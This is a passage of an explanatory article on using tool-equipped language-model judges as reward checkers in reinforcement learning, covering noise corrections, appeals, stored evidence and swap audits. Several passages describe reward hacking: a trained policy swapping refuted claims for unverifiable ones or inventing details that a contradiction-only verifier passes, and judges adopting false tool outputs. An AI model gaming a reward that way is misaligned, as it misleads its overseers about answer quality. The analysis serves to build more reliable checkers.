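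This weakens the argument that rewarding a judge for correct verdicts will teach it how far to trust its tools. The training included false outputs and used known answers, two of the conditions that Themis and TIR-Judge didn't meet, but it still hardly worked. However, the training was small and its search results were synthetic, so more realistic training might do better.

Models often notice the conflict and follow the tool anyway. In the code test, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they gave the false answer. Software could look for such mentions in a judge's reasoning and send those verdicts to a second checker. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't suit every model, because GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4% of the runs in which it gave the false answer.

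### Storing the evidence

If the software stores each search result, an auditor can rerun the judge on the same evidence and check whether the verdict changes. Reusing stored evidence also saves time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares checklists of facts before training and then scores answers without live searches. Its reward took 57 seconds to compute when the steps ran one after another, compared with 235 seconds and about 33 searches for VeriScore. Preparing the checklists took 20 hours, but later training runs can reuse them.

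However, storing search results can turn a random error into a systematic one. If the software stores one bad result and reuses it on every pass, the error no longer averages out, unlike the fresh noise in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Stored pages also go out of date. Developers can limit both problems by repeating some searches on a schedule and reviewing any claim whose label changes.

Licences can be an obstacle too. Yang and colleagues chose their search service because its terms were less restrictive about storing and modifying results. For copyright reasons, they plan to release only the addresses of the pages they used.

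### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that can abstain doesn't have to guess when the evidence is inconclusive. He et al. encourage abstention by giving their fact-checker the full reward for "supported" or "refuted" only if it found all the reference evidence, so a lucky guess earns less than a well-founded verdict. The method needs a dataset that lists the correct evidence for each claim, which an ordinary web search doesn't provide.

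Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a fact-checker that compares a claim with a source document and marks each part as a match, a mismatch or not found. It also states its confidence, which a developer might use to decide when to disregard a verdict. But the training reward adds 0.15 × confidence if the final label is right and subtracts 0.10 × confidence if it is wrong. If the label has a probability p of being right, the average is

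(0.25p − 0.10) × confidence

The expected reward grows with confidence whenever p, the probability that the chosen label is right, is above 0.4. The model chooses between two labels, so the more likely one always has a p of at least 0.5, and full confidence always gives the highest expected reward. With a penalty on the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the expected reward would be highest when the confidence equals p.

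The reward also needs a rule for claims the judge abstains on. In Song and colleagues' sample, excluding inconclusive claims would raise the score from 55% to 95%. Nearly every answer would then score well, and the policy could raise its score further by replacing refuted claims with ones that no page mentions.

*Only Say What You Know* describes a reward with the same weakness. A verifier checks whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents, so an invented detail that no document mentions would pass. A developer could instead leave an answer out of training if the judge can't check enough of its claims. The policy would then gain nothing from unverifiable answers, but it would also learn little about obscure subjects.

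### Sending rejected answers to a second checker

Huang and colleagues improved their policy by rechecking every rejected answer. Cai and colleagues recheck only a sample, and use these rechecks, which they call appeals, to estimate how often the first checker wrongly rejects an answer.

Suppose a rule-based mathematics checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and rejects 700. The software sends each rejected answer, with a probability of 0.1, to a small language model called TinyV. If TinyV receives 70 answers and judges 8 of them right, then about 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 of all the rejected answers were right. The estimated false-reject rate is

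80 ÷ (80 + 300) = 21%

This assumes that the 300 accepted answers are right. That is usually nearly true for rule-based mathematics checkers, but it may not be for a judge that searches the web.

There are two ways to use the estimate. Let a be the false-accept rate, b the false-reject rate and r the checker's score, 1 or 0. The backward correction replaces the score with

corrected reward = (r − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

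With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The checker accepts 80% of right answers, so a right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1 apart from rounding. A wrong answer averages 0, so both averages match the scores an error-free checker would give. But if the checker is very unreliable, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected scores become so large that training can be unstable.

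The forward correction avoids the division and needs only b. It weights each answer's effect on the policy by b if the checker accepted it and by −(1 − b) if the checker rejected it. In the example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. They average 0 for right answers (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0) and −0.7 for wrong answers. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely.

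Cai and colleagues trained four models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage solved on a single attempt.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals alone | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
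| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals with the forward correction beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But with eight attempts per problem, the rule-based checker was slightly ahead on two of the four models.

Appeals alone did worse than the rule-based checker on three models. This may be because the software rechecked only about a tenth of the rejected answers, which left most false rejects in place and added TinyV's own mistakes. Appeals took only about 8,000 TinyV calls for the smallest Qwen model. They also can't catch false accepts, because the software never rechecks an accepted answer.

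### Is the correction responsible for the gains?

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from correcting the noise. Both corrections only rescale or shift the original scores, so the usual normalisation, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore skip some or all of this normalisation in the corrected runs but keep it in the uncorrected ones, so either the correction or the change in normalisation could have helped.

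If every error rate is constant, the uncorrected reward already pushes the policy in the right direction on average, as the gap analysis showed. The corrected runs also differ from ordinary group-relative training in other ways. For example, if the checker rejects all eight answers to a question, ordinary training makes no change, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely. A run that changed the normalisation without using the estimated error rates would help show which of the two explains the results.

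### Why average rates can't fix a systematic error

A stale page can make the checker accept an outdated answer and reject the current one. With the rates above, the backward correction then gives the outdated answer 1.29 and the current one −0.14, so the outdated answer still gets the higher reward. The correction gives every accepted answer the same score and every rejected answer the same lower score, so it can never rank the current answer above the outdated one.

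The correction also leaves smaller biases in place. In the earlier experiment on answer formats, the false-reject rate was 5% for standard formats and 45% for others, or 25% on average if both are equally common. With false accepts at 20%, the corrected rewards for right answers average

standard formats: (0.95 − 0.20) ÷ 0.55 = 1.36

other formats: (0.55 − 0.20) ÷ 0.55 = 0.64

Both should be 1, so the policy still earns about twice as much for using a standard format.

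Even so, the backward and forward corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9% in this experiment, compared with 17.6% for the uncorrected run. Right answers still earned more than wrong ones in every format, and the policy could switch formats without becoming less accurate. Neither condition holds for the stale page, which makes a wrong answer earn more than the right one. For errors that depend on the kind of answer, Cai and colleagues suggest improving the checker itself or estimating its reliability separately for each kind.

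### Auditing the checker as the policy changes

A checker's error rates depend on the answers it receives, so rates measured before training can soon be out of date. During training, developers can regularly sample the policy's current answers, have people or an exact checker label them, and recalculate the false-accept and false-reject rates.

Such an audit needs a lot of labels. Estimating a false-accept rate of about 10% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 wrong answers. A random sample can also include too few of the answers that matter most. If one kind of claim makes up 5% of the policy's output, a sample of 400 claims will include only about 20 of that kind. It helps to sample separately by subject, format and whether the answer has recently changed.

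Appeals can run this audit continuously and with little compute, but only for false rejects. Cai and colleagues update their estimate at every training step and give the newest figure a weight of 0.1, so the estimate reflects half of a sudden change after about seven steps. It misses any false rejects that TinyV fails to detect.

Developers who retrain the checker on the mistakes they find should test it on several datasets. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly retrained a version of their fact-checker on cases like those it had got wrong. After four rounds, its score rose by 14.9 points on one test of invented claims but fell by 12.4 on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions. Its score on their main benchmark changed by only 0.1, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed both effects.

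### A swap audit

A swap audit measures how much a verdict depends on the tool's output. The auditor keeps the question and answer fixed, changes only the output, and counts how often the verdict changes. Li and colleagues' swap test of Themis was a simple version. A fuller audit would add stale and failed outputs and test both a right answer and a wrong one.

The table applies this to the earlier question of when the Higgs boson was discovered, where 2012 is the right answer and 2002 is the wrong one.

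| Observation | Example | Good verdict on "2012" | Good verdict on "2002" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A page that gives 2012 | Accept | Reject |
| Wrong | A page that gives 2002 | Accept, if the judge is sure of the date | Reject, if the judge is sure of the date |
| Stale | A page from 2011 that calls the particle undiscovered | Accept | Reject |
| Failed | A time-out | Same as without the tool | Same as without the tool |

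The judge should also be run twice on the correct observation, because its verdicts can vary even when the evidence is identical. Only changes beyond that variation are due to the swap.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents were more likely to adopt a false observation if it was plausible. They adopted 68.0% of answers that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right one, 36.9% of made-up names and implausible values, and 12.6% of unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. Auditing a judge with only absurd errors would therefore overstate its reliability.

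Knowing the right answer only partly protected models from false tool results. On questions they answered correctly without a tool, the models replaced the right answer with a believable false result 56.4% of the time. For four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, this rate was between 33% and 40%.

The audit also has to deliver the observation through the judge's real tool interface. Six models adopted 40.2% of false code outputs when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the same outputs were presented as information from the user. An audit that pastes false results into the prompt could therefore miss most cases where the judge would accept a false tool output.

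A judge can also make the opposite error and ignore a correct observation. *ToolFailBench* tests agents for this with tool results that deliberately differ from what the model expects. A swap audit can test judges for it with recent facts that contradict the judge's memory. The audit could also include a call that reports success but does nothing, a silent fault that *AgentRobustBench* (2026) proposes for future tests.

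Small audits with planted faults are practical. *DREAMS* (2025), which describes a system for simulating materials, tested the system's judge on 145 realistic tool calls, each either valid or with one planted defect. Based on the majority of three verdicts per call, Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge raised 2 false alarms and missed 5 defects. The judge's rules had been refined with test scenarios of this kind, so unfamiliar faults might be harder to catch.

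A swap audit measures how often a fault changes the verdict. Developers also need to know how often the fault occurs, which they can estimate from stored search results. If 5% of searches return a stale page and a stale page flips 60% of verdicts, about 3% of all verdicts will flip, but the judge will get most verdicts wrong on the questions with stale pages.
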